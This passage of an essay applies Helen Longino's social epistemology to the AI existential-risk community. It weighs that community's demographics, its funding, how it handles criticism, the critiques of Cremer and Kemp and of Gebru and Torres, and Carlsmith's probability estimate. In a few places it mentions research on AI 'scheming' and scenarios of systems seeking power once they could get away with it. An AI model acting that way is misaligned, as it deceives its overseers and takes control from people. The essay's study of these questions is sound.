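The remaining condition is tempered equality of intellectual authority. In 1990 Longino asked simply for equality, to rule out communities where some assumptions prevail because the people who hold them have political power. She later added "tempered" to allow for differences in ability and training. On quantum entanglement, a physicist may fairly get more of a hearing than a novelist. A community fails the condition if its members doubt a physicist's explanation because she is a woman, or if it keeps women and racial minorities from training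 as physicists.

A field can have plenty of debate and still meet these conditions poorly. After the 2008 financial crisis, many economists blamed the type of model that dominated macroeconomics. Lari, in *The problems of macroeconomics as institutional problems*, uses Longino's conditions to argue that the underlying problems are institutional.

### No group has the last word

Longino and the standpoint theorists both want more varied research communities, but only the standpoint theorists treat some groups as better placed to notice mistakes. A community gains from each perspective that differs from the common one, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Social Epistemology*, greater variety gives it more chances to expose assumptions many of its members share.

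In the dispute over tools, for example, Longino is interested in how each theory helps people see what the other takes for granted. She does not claim that the gathering theory is better than the hunting theory. By her reasoning, an all-feminist department would benefit from a non-feminist colleague.

Variety achieves little, however, without uptake of criticism. A community could recruit people from every background, publish their objections and carry on as before. Longino's view therefore demands more than better representation. It is also easier to apply than standpoint theory, because nobody has to judge whether a group has achieved a standpoint. An outsider can check whether journals print criticism and whether anyone replies.

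### Is truth only what a community agrees on?

If a belief counts as objective because it has survived a community's criticism, truth can seem to be whatever the community agrees on. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce came close to saying this in 1878, when he described truth as the opinion that all investigators are fated to reach in the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he may have meant only that reality eventually produces agreement.

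Longino makes no such claim about truth. She locates objectivity in the process of criticism, not in its results, so a community could meet all four conditions and still be wrong. Its theories must still fit the evidence. *Inclusion and Objectivity* (2001) argues that her account nevertheless fails to do justice to realist intuitions, roughly the thought that the facts don't depend on what anyone thinks.

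The worry is stronger for values. Longino concedes that criticism removes individual quirks but leaves in place the assumptions a whole culture shares. Bueter asks what, other than agreement, makes the surviving values legitimate. Longino answers that people will by then have argued about these values, which they previously shared without noticing. That is an improvement, though people can argue about a bad value for years and still keep it. Janet Kourany and Kristen Intemann, two feminist philosophers of science, think the theory is relativist and that this undermines its feminist purpose. Conti Lorenzo (2020), in *Is Helen Longino's Contextual Empiricism a Feminist Philosophy of Science?*, replies that admitting any theory that accepts the four conditions is not a weakness.

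Longino's defenders seem to be right that she does not reduce truth to agreement. Social objectivity therefore gives people a reason to be confident in a claim but does not guarantee that it is true. If a group of forecasters ignores its critics, outsiders have less reason to trust its risk estimate, but they cannot infer from this whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### Which criticism deserves an answer

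No community can answer every critic, so someone has to decide which criticism is relevant. Lari finds two different principles for deciding this in Longino's work. The first allows critics to challenge a community's goals, which the community must then defend or revise. The second requires a community to respond only to criticism that bears on the goals it already has.

The two principles conflict in the case of feminist economics. In Lari's account, mainstream economists aim to explain behaviour with a certain set of tools, including models in which people make the best choice they can. Some feminist economists want the field to study everything people do to keep each other alive and well, including unpaid childcare, and to use interviews as well as statistics. The first principle requires mainstream economists to reply to them, but the second allows mainstream economists to ignore them,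 because studying childcare and conducting interviews would take time away from the goals economists now pursue.

Lari's solution is to separate two levels of discussion. In ordinary scientific discussion, people argue about the means to a given end. For example, an economist who objects that field experiments do not generalise takes it for granted that the goal is general knowledge. In such discussions, a community can reasonably set aside criticism that is irrelevant to its goals. It cannot do this when the goals themselves are under discussion, because it would be using them to shield themselves from criticism. Critics of the goals can earn a reply by appealing to a reasonable view of what science as a whole is for.

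This resolves most of the conflict and helps to sort complaints about research on AI risk. If a critic says that forecasters rely on a false assumption about how companies behave, she is criticizing their means, and her objection is relevant to any forecaster who wants accurate numbers. A critic who says that the same people should study discrimination by today's AI systems is criticizing their goals. She may deserve an answer too, but her being right would not show that any estimate is mistaken.

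Someone still has to judge whether a critic's view of science is reasonable. Sample (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, argues that every account of good reasons for belief excludes some people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, people who favoured treatment with hydroxychloroquine resented the preference for randomised trials and wanted anecdotes to count as evidence. Sample thinks that Longino's own rules rest on a form of political liberalism and that philosophers should defend such commitments openly. This is a fair point, but it applies to anyone who proposes rules for inquiry, including those who would leave such judgements to experts.

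### Must a community make room for racists?

Longino writes that dissenting voices "must be cultivated". In 2011 Hicks pointed out that nothing in Longino's four conditions seems to limit this to people whom scientists have wrongly excluded. A community without racists would apparently become more objective if it trained some. Hicks's example was Nazi race science, and the puzzle was long known as the Nazi problem, though Hicks now calls it pernicious diversity. A present-day counterpart is hereditarianism, the attempt to explain racial inequalities by innate biological differences.

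A common reply is that racist scientists ignore their critics, so they fail the uptake condition and the community may sideline them. Hicks objects that it takes time and specialist knowledge to establish whether hereditarians have answered their critics, and that hereditarians say their opponents refuse to listen. Hicks also thinks the reply gives the wrong reason for sidelining racist scientists, since people object to Nazi scientists because they are Nazis and would still object if those scientists answered every criticism.

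Kristina Rolin also appeals to equality of authority. Racists cannot meet this condition because they discount what people say based on the speaker's race. This argument works only if equality means that members of the community treat each other as equals. If it means only that everyone competes under the same rules, a racist may compete too.

Hicks now endorses the stronger kind of equality and would have funders and journals demand more of hereditarian research before they support it, without banning it. A community that insists on this kind of equality is no longer neutral, because Americans disagree bitterly about it, as the legal fight over affirmative action shows. Kirstin Borgerson, another of Longino's defenders, would rather stay neutral and let even bigots argue their case.

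In 2011, Hicks considered a middle course, in which a community admits anyone who takes part in good faith. Participants would have to sincerely accept that all members have equal standing and that people can disagree without being irrational. This would exclude Nazis, who could only pretend to accept it. Hicks worried that the rule would also exclude some religious feminists, who believe that men and women have different rights and duties, and standpoint theorists, who want some groups to have more authority than others. Bueter is willing to exclude the religious feminists if they deny equal standing. She thinks the standpoint theorists can stay, because a standpoint takes work to achieve and can count as a kind of competence, which tempered equality allows for.

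Good faith looks like the best test for a community that mainly wants accurate beliefs. Someone who dismisses arguments because of who made them contributes little criticism and probably discourages others from offering it. Hicks's case against racist science is moral and may well be decisive, but it does not show that exclusion makes a community's beliefs more accurate. One of Hicks's reviewers suggested keeping the moral question separate from the question of objectivity, so that a community might sometimes choose to be less objective to prevent harm.

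### What kind of diversity the argument supports

Longino asks mainly for diversity of values and background assumptions. Intemann, who sides with the standpoint theorists on this, asks for diversity of social position, because experience can make people doubt what others take for granted. Bueter sees no need to choose between the two. A person may doubt that economic inequality is natural because she believes in equality, or because she has been poor and found that hard work did not get her out of it. But experience and values are only loosely correlated. Two gay people who grew up with the same prejudices around them may disagree about whether gay couples should adopt children.

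Diversity of theories also matters. The philosopher Kathleen Okruhlik observes that scientists who choose the best of several sexist theories end up with a sexist theory, however carefully they choose. If nobody has thought of a rival theory, the data that would support it may not exist either. For example, researchers who assumed that certain substances were harmless below some threshold had little reason to study lower doses, and the data they collected fitted the assumption. Researchers who used a different model studied lower doses and found effects.

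Longino's premises require only that somebody in the discussion lacks the assumption in question. They therefore apply directly to intellectual homogeneity, which is similarity in training, methods, values or background assumptions. Demographic homogeneity, which is similarity in gender, race, age, class or nationality, matters to the argument only so far as demographically similar people share assumptions. Men and women from five continents who all learned the subject from the same few teachers might share an assumption that a more intellectually varied group of white men would notice. How often demographic variety brings intellectual variety is a factual question, and the answer may differ by subject.

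The argument also does not ensure that anyone gets fair treatment. Carla Fehr, a feminist philosopher, warns of "epistemic free-riding", in which a community benefits from criticism by a few marginalised researchers while keeping them in badly paid, temporary jobs. The benefit may not last, since a researcher on a one-year contract has good reason not to criticise the person who decides whether to renew it.

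## Who makes up the AI existential-risk community and how it treats criticism

Longino's argument counts against a community only if its members share assumptions and fail to answer the people who question them. Nobody has a list of everyone in the AI existential-risk community, so most of the evidence comes from effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Both groups overlap with the community, but many effective altruists do not work on AI, and many safety researchers work on harms much smaller than extinction.

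### Mostly men, like the rest of AI

The nearest thing to a census of this community is the Effective Altruism Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. Of the 2,078 people who took part in 2024, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, and the rest were non-binary or described their gender in some other way. Three quarters were white, and the median age was 31. About 70% leaned left politically and under 5% leaned right. Of those who named a university, nearly 30% had attended one ranked in the top 25.

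The movement has become somewhat more mixed over time. Men made up 75.9% of respondents in 2014, but their share has stayed roughly flat since 2018, and women's share fell by three points between 2022 and 2024. The white share fell from 88.5% in 2017 to 75%, and the median age has risen from 25 to 31 since 2014. Recent joiners include more women than long-standing members do. This may mean the movement now recruits more women, or that women leave it sooner.

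These figures are only a rough guide to the AI existential-risk community. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or farm animals, and plenty of people who worry about AI don't consider themselves effective altruists. Respondents choose whether to take part, and about 40% fewer did so in 2024 than in 2022. Nobody knows the movement's true make-up, so researchers can't correct for who is missing.

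The research side is probably more male than the movement as a whole. Men were more likely than women to name research as their main career strategy (20.2% versus 14%), which works out to nearly four male researchers for every female one. A survey by the company AE Studio found about nine men for every woman among alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

The gender imbalance is smaller among newcomers. MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 trainee AI safety researchers with about 100 mentors in each round, had 2,210 applications for summer 2026, up from 878 three rounds earlier, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* counts 918 men, 430 women and 25 non-binary people among the summer 2026 applicants who gave their gender. Women made up 31% of this group,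 compared with 24% three rounds earlier. The mentors were much more male, at least in winter 2023–24, when MATS counted about 12 men for each woman.

A gender gap like the one among MATS applicants is normal in AI. The journalist Josie Cox reports that women made up 26% of US hires into AI occupations in 2025, compared with half of hires into other jobs. The Hitavada's *Only 30 pc professionals in AI are women* (2026) cites a UN Women figure of 30% for AI professionals. The Living Library's *Diversity in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* describes a low share of women among authors at every conference studied, and lower diversity in general at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. So we can learn very little about existential-risk research in particular from the share of women among effective altruists or MATS applicants.

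The senior ranks may be an exception. Women were 18% of US hires with the title "Member of Technical Staff", which AI companies give to some of their best-paid researchers and engineers. That is low, but about twice the share of women among the MATS mentors or in AE Studio's sample. The mentor figure comes from a single round, though, and a few more women would have changed it a lot.

Race and nationality may set the community apart more than gender does. The AI conferences draw many authors from China as well as the United States and the European Union, but only about 10% of respondents to the Effective Altruism Survey were Asian.

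### Shared books and shared funders

Longino's argument depends more on what community members have read and who trained them than on whether they are men. The fullest study of this is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024). It examines four ways people form and pass on beliefs about AI risk: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, have merged into one community with its own values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Members recruit people and do research through many of the same channels, so each activity strengthens the other.

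They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a university society that reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of machines cleverer than people. She finds the forums, decides on a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job at an AI company, and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. She can do all this without meeting anyone who thinks the whole subject is a mistake.

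The study describes this community in depth but doesn't compare it with its rivals, so it can't show that the pattern is unusual. Economics students, for example, also read the same few textbooks, join societies and enter essay competitions.

Funding in the AI existential-risk community is more concentrated than in most academic fields. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that government agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most non-profits in the field rely on donors who worry about advanced AI and very often have ties to effective altruism. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on the transition to advanced AI since January 2024. Donors in the same circle fund much of the training of new researchers, including MATS. Grant-makers, researchers and company staff are often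 friends, former colleagues or partners, and many live within a few miles of one another around San Francisco.

Some of the community's money reaches people outside it. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that computer science professors had taken grants from the FTX Future Fund to get out of teaching for a semester, without looking into the ideas behind the fund. (The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed the fund in 2022, and it closed when his company collapsed that year.) She added that people on the forums had advised each other to play down links to effective altruism. If that is common, an outsider who counts the organisations warning about AI will overestimate how many reached that view independently.

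The way the field selects newcomers may also keep their opinions similar. MATS (2026) analysed five rounds of applications and found that a reference from an AI safety organisation helped an applicant more than any other kind of reference. Such references only weakly predicted how mentors later rated the fellows, and most of that information was already elsewhere in the application. MATS also scores how well applicants' "theory of change", their account of how their work would reduce risk, fits the programme. These filters favour applicants who already know people in the field and agree with them, although with about 18 applicants for each place, it is reasonable to want people who know the subject and care about it.

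Most of these people trained in computer science or mathematics. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield gives an example of what people with this training may miss. She was interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts that the research organisation FAR AI conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. She says many alignment researchers assume that there is a set of "human values" that everyone more or less agrees on and that an AI system could learn. Social scientists tend to see norms as things that people keep working out among themselves, and that vary by place and change over time. Longino expects outsiders to notice background assumptions like the one Hadfield describes.

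Participants in the same interviews also disagreed a good deal. Seven of the 17 accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes power, and two rejected it outright. Others worried more about extreme inequality, institutional collapse, or people gradually losing control. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. The interviewer had expected much less opposition to the standard views, but had looked for a range of opinions. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is among the most pessimistic in the field.

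All 17 people in the sample thought existential risk from AI worth taking seriously, since the sample included only people who did. Members therefore disagree about how a catastrophe would happen and what to do about it, but seldom about whether the subject is worth a career. These disagreements should still expose many weak steps in a risk estimate, though they are less likely to expose an assumption that brought people into the field.

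### Places to criticise

The community does fairly well on the first of Longino's conditions, recognised venues for criticism. Members do much of their arguing on two public websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and post long objections to each other's work within days. Transformer describes LessWrong discussions as more detailed and good-natured than academics usually manage. Some of the criticism appears with the help of the people it concerns. Coefficient Giving, for example, is the main funder of Transformer, which published the report on the field's dependence on Coefficient Giving. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR AI, says in the FAR AI interviews that the AI safety community has quite possibly harmed the world.

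In 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 to six entries in the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, which sought considerations that might change its mind about AI risk and how soon advanced AI would arrive. Ahmed and colleagues count prize competitions among the ways the community spreads its ideas. The same contest can both invite disagreement and spread those ideas, because entrants have to learn the funder's reasoning before disputing it, and the funder chooses the question.

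The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, accepts new members once existing members trust them. People can earn that trust by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong, but working on alignment professionally is not enough. A sceptical professor who doesn't want to spend months on LessWrong will probably stay away, and the forum's members are unlikely to meet her at a conference either. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor, reported that non-academic safety researchers had told him they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

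Researchers in this community have some reason to publish without peer review. Even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI, and overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviews. But peer review forces authors to answer at least a few people they did not choose.

Critics also need access to the research. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, thought that groups such as MIRI had kept too many of their results secret, for fear of helping companies build more powerful systems. Companies also hold back work that could make them look bad. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

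The best-known account of pressure on critics comes from Carla Zoe Cremer, who wrote a paper with Luke Kemp arguing that the field lacks a rigorous method and depends too much on one set of values. When the paper came out, Cremer (2021) described its review in *Democratising Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree, and it had reached its 28th version. Many reviewers were helpful and argued fairly, but others accused Cremer and Kemp of bad faith, and some tried to stop publication, mostly because they feared the paper would offend funders. Cremer writes that these same people had told her the community welcomes criticism.

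The paper was published, and anyone could discuss it on the community's own forum, so in that sense the forum was open to criticism. But there is no way to count the papers that people decided not to write. Many people privately thanked the authors and said they would not have dared to write this one, and some who agreed with it asked not to be named.

### Whether anyone changes their mind

Longino's second condition, uptake, is harder to assess, as the replies to Cremer's post show. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, apologised for what she had gone through and offered to help fund critical work. Another grant-maker wrote that the paper would not count against its authors in his decisions. Someone from Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned them about angry funders did not speak for it. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grant-maker, also wanted to pay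 for critiques.

These generous replies came within days, but they were about how funders treat critics. None discussed a particular argument about how to study existential risk, and MacAskill said he had only had time to skim the paper.

One reader thought Cremer and Kemp's paper was poorly argued because it covered too much, asserted things without defending them, and ignored answers that people in the field had already given. For instance, Cremer and Kemp questioned whether slowing some technologies while speeding up others was more practical than banning the dangerous ones, and this reader could not believe that none of 20 reviewers had given them the argument that it was. Another reader replied that Cremer and Kemp were only trying to show how values enter into the dominant approach, not to refute it. Several people argued over whether the paper opposed technological progress, quoting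 passages from it to one another.

That is real engagement with criticism. If the complaint about ignored answers is fair, the authors also fell short on uptake. The thread can't show whether anyone later changed their estimate of a risk.

Practice in the field has changed in ways that some critics wanted. Nine of the 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* complained that the case for AI risk had relied too heavily on abstract argument, above all by Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but people were happier with the amount of experimental work being done by then. Three said that the community had underrated public opinion and government policy for years, and many people now work on policy. It is unclear how much of this change critics caused. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, defended the earlier theoretical work, arguing that there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment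 on. By his account, researchers changed their methods when better models arrived, which is a good reason to change but isn't uptake of criticism.

The community seems to respond less to criticism from people further outside it. Eight of the 17 called the field too insular, and two of them had AI ethics researchers in mind, who study harms such as discrimination by existing systems. These two said that many safety researchers had dismissed such concerns because extinction would be so much worse. In Lari's terms, this is mostly a disagreement about goals. But ethics researchers also know about means, such as how companies behave when someone finds a fault in their product, and safety researchers who ignore their views on goals will probably not learn this from them.

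Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), measured how rarely AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped who had written papers with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration between the fields counts once in the total but lowers the figure for each field. About 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the fields.

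Ethics researchers thus keep to themselves nearly as much as safety researchers do. The gap may also be smaller than it sounds, since about half of these authors had published work that matched keywords from both fields. But Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forums, so they missed the people who write mainly for LessWrong, who may be the most isolated of all. Co-authorship is also a poor measure of uptake, because people can answer a critic without writing a paper with her. A better measure would count how often members of each field cite and answer the other's objections, as Lari did for feminist economics. Without such a count, nobody can say how often this community revises a belief because of an outsider.

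### Standards that both sides accept

Members of the community tend to put numbers on their beliefs, which helps their critics. They are also fairly open about weaknesses. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers against a list of good practices and found that nine discussed their limitations substantively.

Navaie's other results were worse. Only four of the ten papers reported how a system behaved in the worst case or under attack, and only one met the standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie did all the coding alone. The test for outside checks is also rather harsh, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has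 had time to do. It would be fairer to look again a few years later to see whether anyone had tried.

Without agreed standards, it is hard to tell a strong result from a popular one. Transformer quotes researchers who compare work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with research on ape language 50 years ago. They think confirmation bias and insularity misled the ape researchers. They fear the same problems affect scheming research, because a small, overlapping group of authors, all worried about powerful AI, wrote most of the papers. They take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it.

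People may also apply a standard more strictly to conclusions they dislike. Cremer complains that reviewers demanded far more proof from her and Kemp than the field had demanded for its favourite ideas, some of which had almost no peer-reviewed research behind them. Her sceptical readers would say that the paper needed more proof because it was weaker. Both explanations fit what happened, and nobody tested them by showing reviewers a paper of the same quality with an orthodox conclusion.

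The bias can also run in the other direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its harms. A researcher who moves from a company to a charity worried about extinction may find that reassuring results are now the awkward ones. Someone who knew about only one of these employers might expect published risk estimates to be too high if it was the charity, or too low if it was the company.

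### Who gets a hearing

Longino's remaining condition is tempered equality of intellectual authority. Women who apply to MATS do about as well as men. In summer 2026, mentors judged 8.3% of the men and 7.0% of the women good enough, a difference that could easily be chance, and women did slightly better in two of the three previous rounds. This is some evidence against bias in selection, but it doesn't show who decided not to apply or whom people listen to afterwards.

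The community has a marked hierarchy. Four of the 17 people in *Big Picture AI Safety* said that too many members adopt the views of a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and one of the four spoke of hero worship. Another, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realising it. Some of this deference may be earned, since these leaders took the subject seriously when almost nobody else did.

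It also helps to know the person who is hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". Most employers would say the same, but in a field this small the habit could keep out a large share of people with unfamiliar assumptions. The activist Holly Elmore, another of the 17, suspects that some members want to work only with people who think as they do.

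Outsiders have trouble being heard elsewhere in computing too. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe a data science course in which they had to delete unusual patients from a set of medical records to make a model work better. They noticed that these patients were people like themselves. The course included a question about the ethics of this, but students had to delete the records whatever they answered. The recollections of three graduate students cannot show how common such experiences are, but they suggest that a woman who felt out of place in AI safety might have felt much the same in an ordinary computer science department.

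Dependence on a few donors is more specific to existential-risk research. Senior scholars told Cremer and Kemp in private that criticizing leading figures could cost them and their institutions money from Open Philanthropy and similar sources. Cremer wrote that she did not know whether this fear was justified, and the funders publicly denied that it was. Their denials probably reassured some people, but when a scholar keeps quiet because she expects to lose a grant, neither her field nor the funder hears her objection, even if the funder would not have refused her.

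Readers of Cremer's post also argued over what funders owe critics. One said funders have a duty to limit the reach of bad arguments that could do harm, but admitted that these are hard to tell from arguments that merely challenge the accepted view. Others thought this gave funders far too much power over what people hear. Another pointed out that a Christian charity may prefer Christians, and an animal charity may prefer people who care about animals.

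That seems right for a charity that wants to spread a view it already holds. But a funder that wants to estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe has a reason to support competent people who expect to find that the risk is low. Those it turns away can in principle apply elsewhere, but most other funders in this field share its outlook.

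## The argument that a homogeneous community produces biased estimates

Shared funders and a shared outlook are good reasons to examine the AI existential-risk community's estimates closely. Many critics go further and say that the estimates are wrong, or that the worry is misplaced, because of the kind of people who hold it. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes the usual charge from AI ethics researchers, which is that alignment researchers, who are mostly highly educated white men from well-off and secular backgrounds, claim to act for humanity but overlook social considerations that other people would think important.

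Critics rarely fill in the steps between "these people are alike" and "their estimates are wrong". Longino's account of evidence supplies most of them:

1. Any estimate of existential risk from AI depends on background assumptions that the data do not settle.
2. Members of the AI existential-risk community share many of these assumptions.
3. They share them partly because of who they are, meaning their gender, race, class, education and moral outlook.
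4. People from other backgrounds would dispute some of these assumptions, and with good reason.

Therefore the community's risk estimates are probably biased.

This conclusion does not quite follow. An assumption that outsiders dispute may still be true, and if it is false, the premises do not establish whether it makes the estimates too high or too low.

Critics also have different errors in mind. Homogeneity could distort how a community defines a catastrophe, which risks it chooses to study, or how probable it thinks a given risk is. Evidence of one distortion is often not evidence of the others.

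### What counts as a catastrophe

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp gave the fullest version of the argument in *Democratising Risk*. Both worked in the field when they wrote it in 2021, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Nick Bostrom directed, and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they think has dominated the field since Bostrom's papers of the early 2000s. It combines three beliefs. Transhumanists think it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond the human, such as vastly longer lives or minds that run on computers. Total utilitarians think people should maximise the sum of well-being, so that creating an extra happy person counts as a gain. Strong longtermists think that in some decisions the effects on the far future matter most.

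Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers extinction and also the loss of the potential for "desirable future development", by which he means reaching technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. If people lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years but made no more major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe under his definition, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone next week. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put the two in the same class. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and total utilitarians are a fraction of those.

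Toby Ord later gave a more neutral definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and left "potential" open. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take its time working out what its potential is. *Democratising Risk* argues that this plan is circular, because nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without some idea of what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's openly transhumanist definition in one respect, because readers can see the values in it and reject them. They also concede that the problem mostly disappears for extinction, which people with very different moral views agree is bad.

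Writers in the humanities have criticized the definition on other grounds. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* criticizes Bostrom for treating mortality itself as a problem to solve. Existentialists such as Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon started instead from finite, bodily lives, including lives under sexism and colonial rule. Someone persuaded by this would list different catastrophes but have no new information about how likely any of them is.

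### Which risks get studied

The best-known short version of the argument is *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a 2016 New York Times essay by the AI researcher Kate Crawford. The essay is about software used by courts, police forces and employers that could discriminate by race and sex. In its closing lines, quoted by Boing Boing, Crawford observes that the loudest voices on superintelligence are affluent white men. She suggests that for them the biggest threat is perhaps "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator", while people who already face bias are living with the threats now.

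Crawford's point is about attention. A man whom judges, lenders and employers have always treated well has had little reason to notice what biased software does, which may explain why he does not study it. This does not show that he overestimates the danger he studies instead. Boing Boing obscured this distinction when it presented her essay as an attack on "hypothetical science fiction disasters", because the two sides disagree about whether the disasters are science fiction.

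Cremer and Kemp describe in more detail how the field picks its risks. Researchers take one hazard at a time and ask whether it could kill everyone. This test makes AI look like a greater risk than climate change, because nobody can rule out that a system not yet built would kill everyone, whereas scientists know a lot about climate change. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much each process adds to the total chance of extinction, given everything else that might go wrong. Their example is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, which looks fairly harmless on its own. If a war then destroyed the equipment, the warming that the particles had masked would arrive all at once, on top of the war.

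The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the harshest version of the argument in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they trace these movements through transhumanism back to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual task. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, also charges that eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those who want to build AGI.

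Gebru and Torres treat hopes of an AI utopia and fears of an AI apocalypse as closely connected. They argue that a company that talks about extinction can call itself a safety organisation and so avoid answering for what it does to its workers and users today. This is again mainly a claim about which risks get attention, though their criticism of the utopia also bears on what counts as a loss. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and should not do. This argument supports the pessimists, since a forecaster who accepted it would have a reason to raise her estimate of existential risk.

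### How likely it is

Critics have said much less about probability. Cremer and Kemp come closest to addressing it. They doubt the survey of machine-learning researchers on which Ord based his figure for AI, and they see no way to check whether such figures are accurate. They also identify technological determinism as a background assumption that could distort the figures. This is the belief that people will eventually build any powerful technology, whatever anyone decides. They cite weather modification as a counterexample. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 international treaty seems to have stopped most further research. Forecasters who give too little weight to this kind of restraint will overestimate the chance that someone builds a dangerous AI system.

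*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues directly about probability. It holds that after 60 years without recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) or strategic misalignment, people should lower their estimates of a catastrophe in the near future. This is a good kind of argument, and its merit doesn't depend on the forecasters' gender or where they come from. But it is weaker now, because AI systems do a growing share of the research at the companies that make them.

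Crawford therefore supports the charge about the choice of risks. Gebru and Torres support that charge and, to some extent, the charge about definitions. Cremer and Kemp support both of these and part of the charge about probability. People who cite all of them to show that the estimates are too high are mostly citing them for something they did not argue.

Cremer and Kemp propose four changes. Researchers should separate the study of how likely catastrophes are from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They should state their moral and factual assumptions. They should borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, in which risk depends on the hazard, people's exposure and vulnerability to it, and the harm that a bad response can do. The field should recruit people with different values and beliefs, and put its policy proposals before assemblies of ordinary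 citizens.

Giving a separate probability for each outcome would take forecasters little effort and would help at once. Newspapers have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe this century as the chance of extinction, though it also covers futures in which people survive. With separate numbers, readers could add up the probabilities of the outcomes they themselves think terrible.

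### One estimate taken apart

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate already partly does this. He kept the question of value separate from the rest, so readers can see fairly precisely where background assumptions enter. *AI Probability Trees* lists his six figures, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Figure | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI systems that are very capable, make plans and understand power | 65% | Technology |
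| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Technology and markets |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | Technology |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Technology, and companies' decisions about release |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Institutions, and how capable the systems are |
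| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Values |

The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate, and progress in AI has made the first probability in the calculation look low. Setting it to 100% and leaving the rest alone gives about 8%. People of any background can see this kind of evidence, so they have some chance of correcting a shared mistake about the technology.

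The fifth figure is different because, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith expects that early failures would provoke a response, such as product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He points out that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, that fewer have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that scientists do not clone people. But the response could fail. AI might improve too fast for anyone to learn from the early failures. Safe methods might cost more, so that careful companies lose to careless ones. Or a system might behave well for years after its release and seek power only once it could get away with it.

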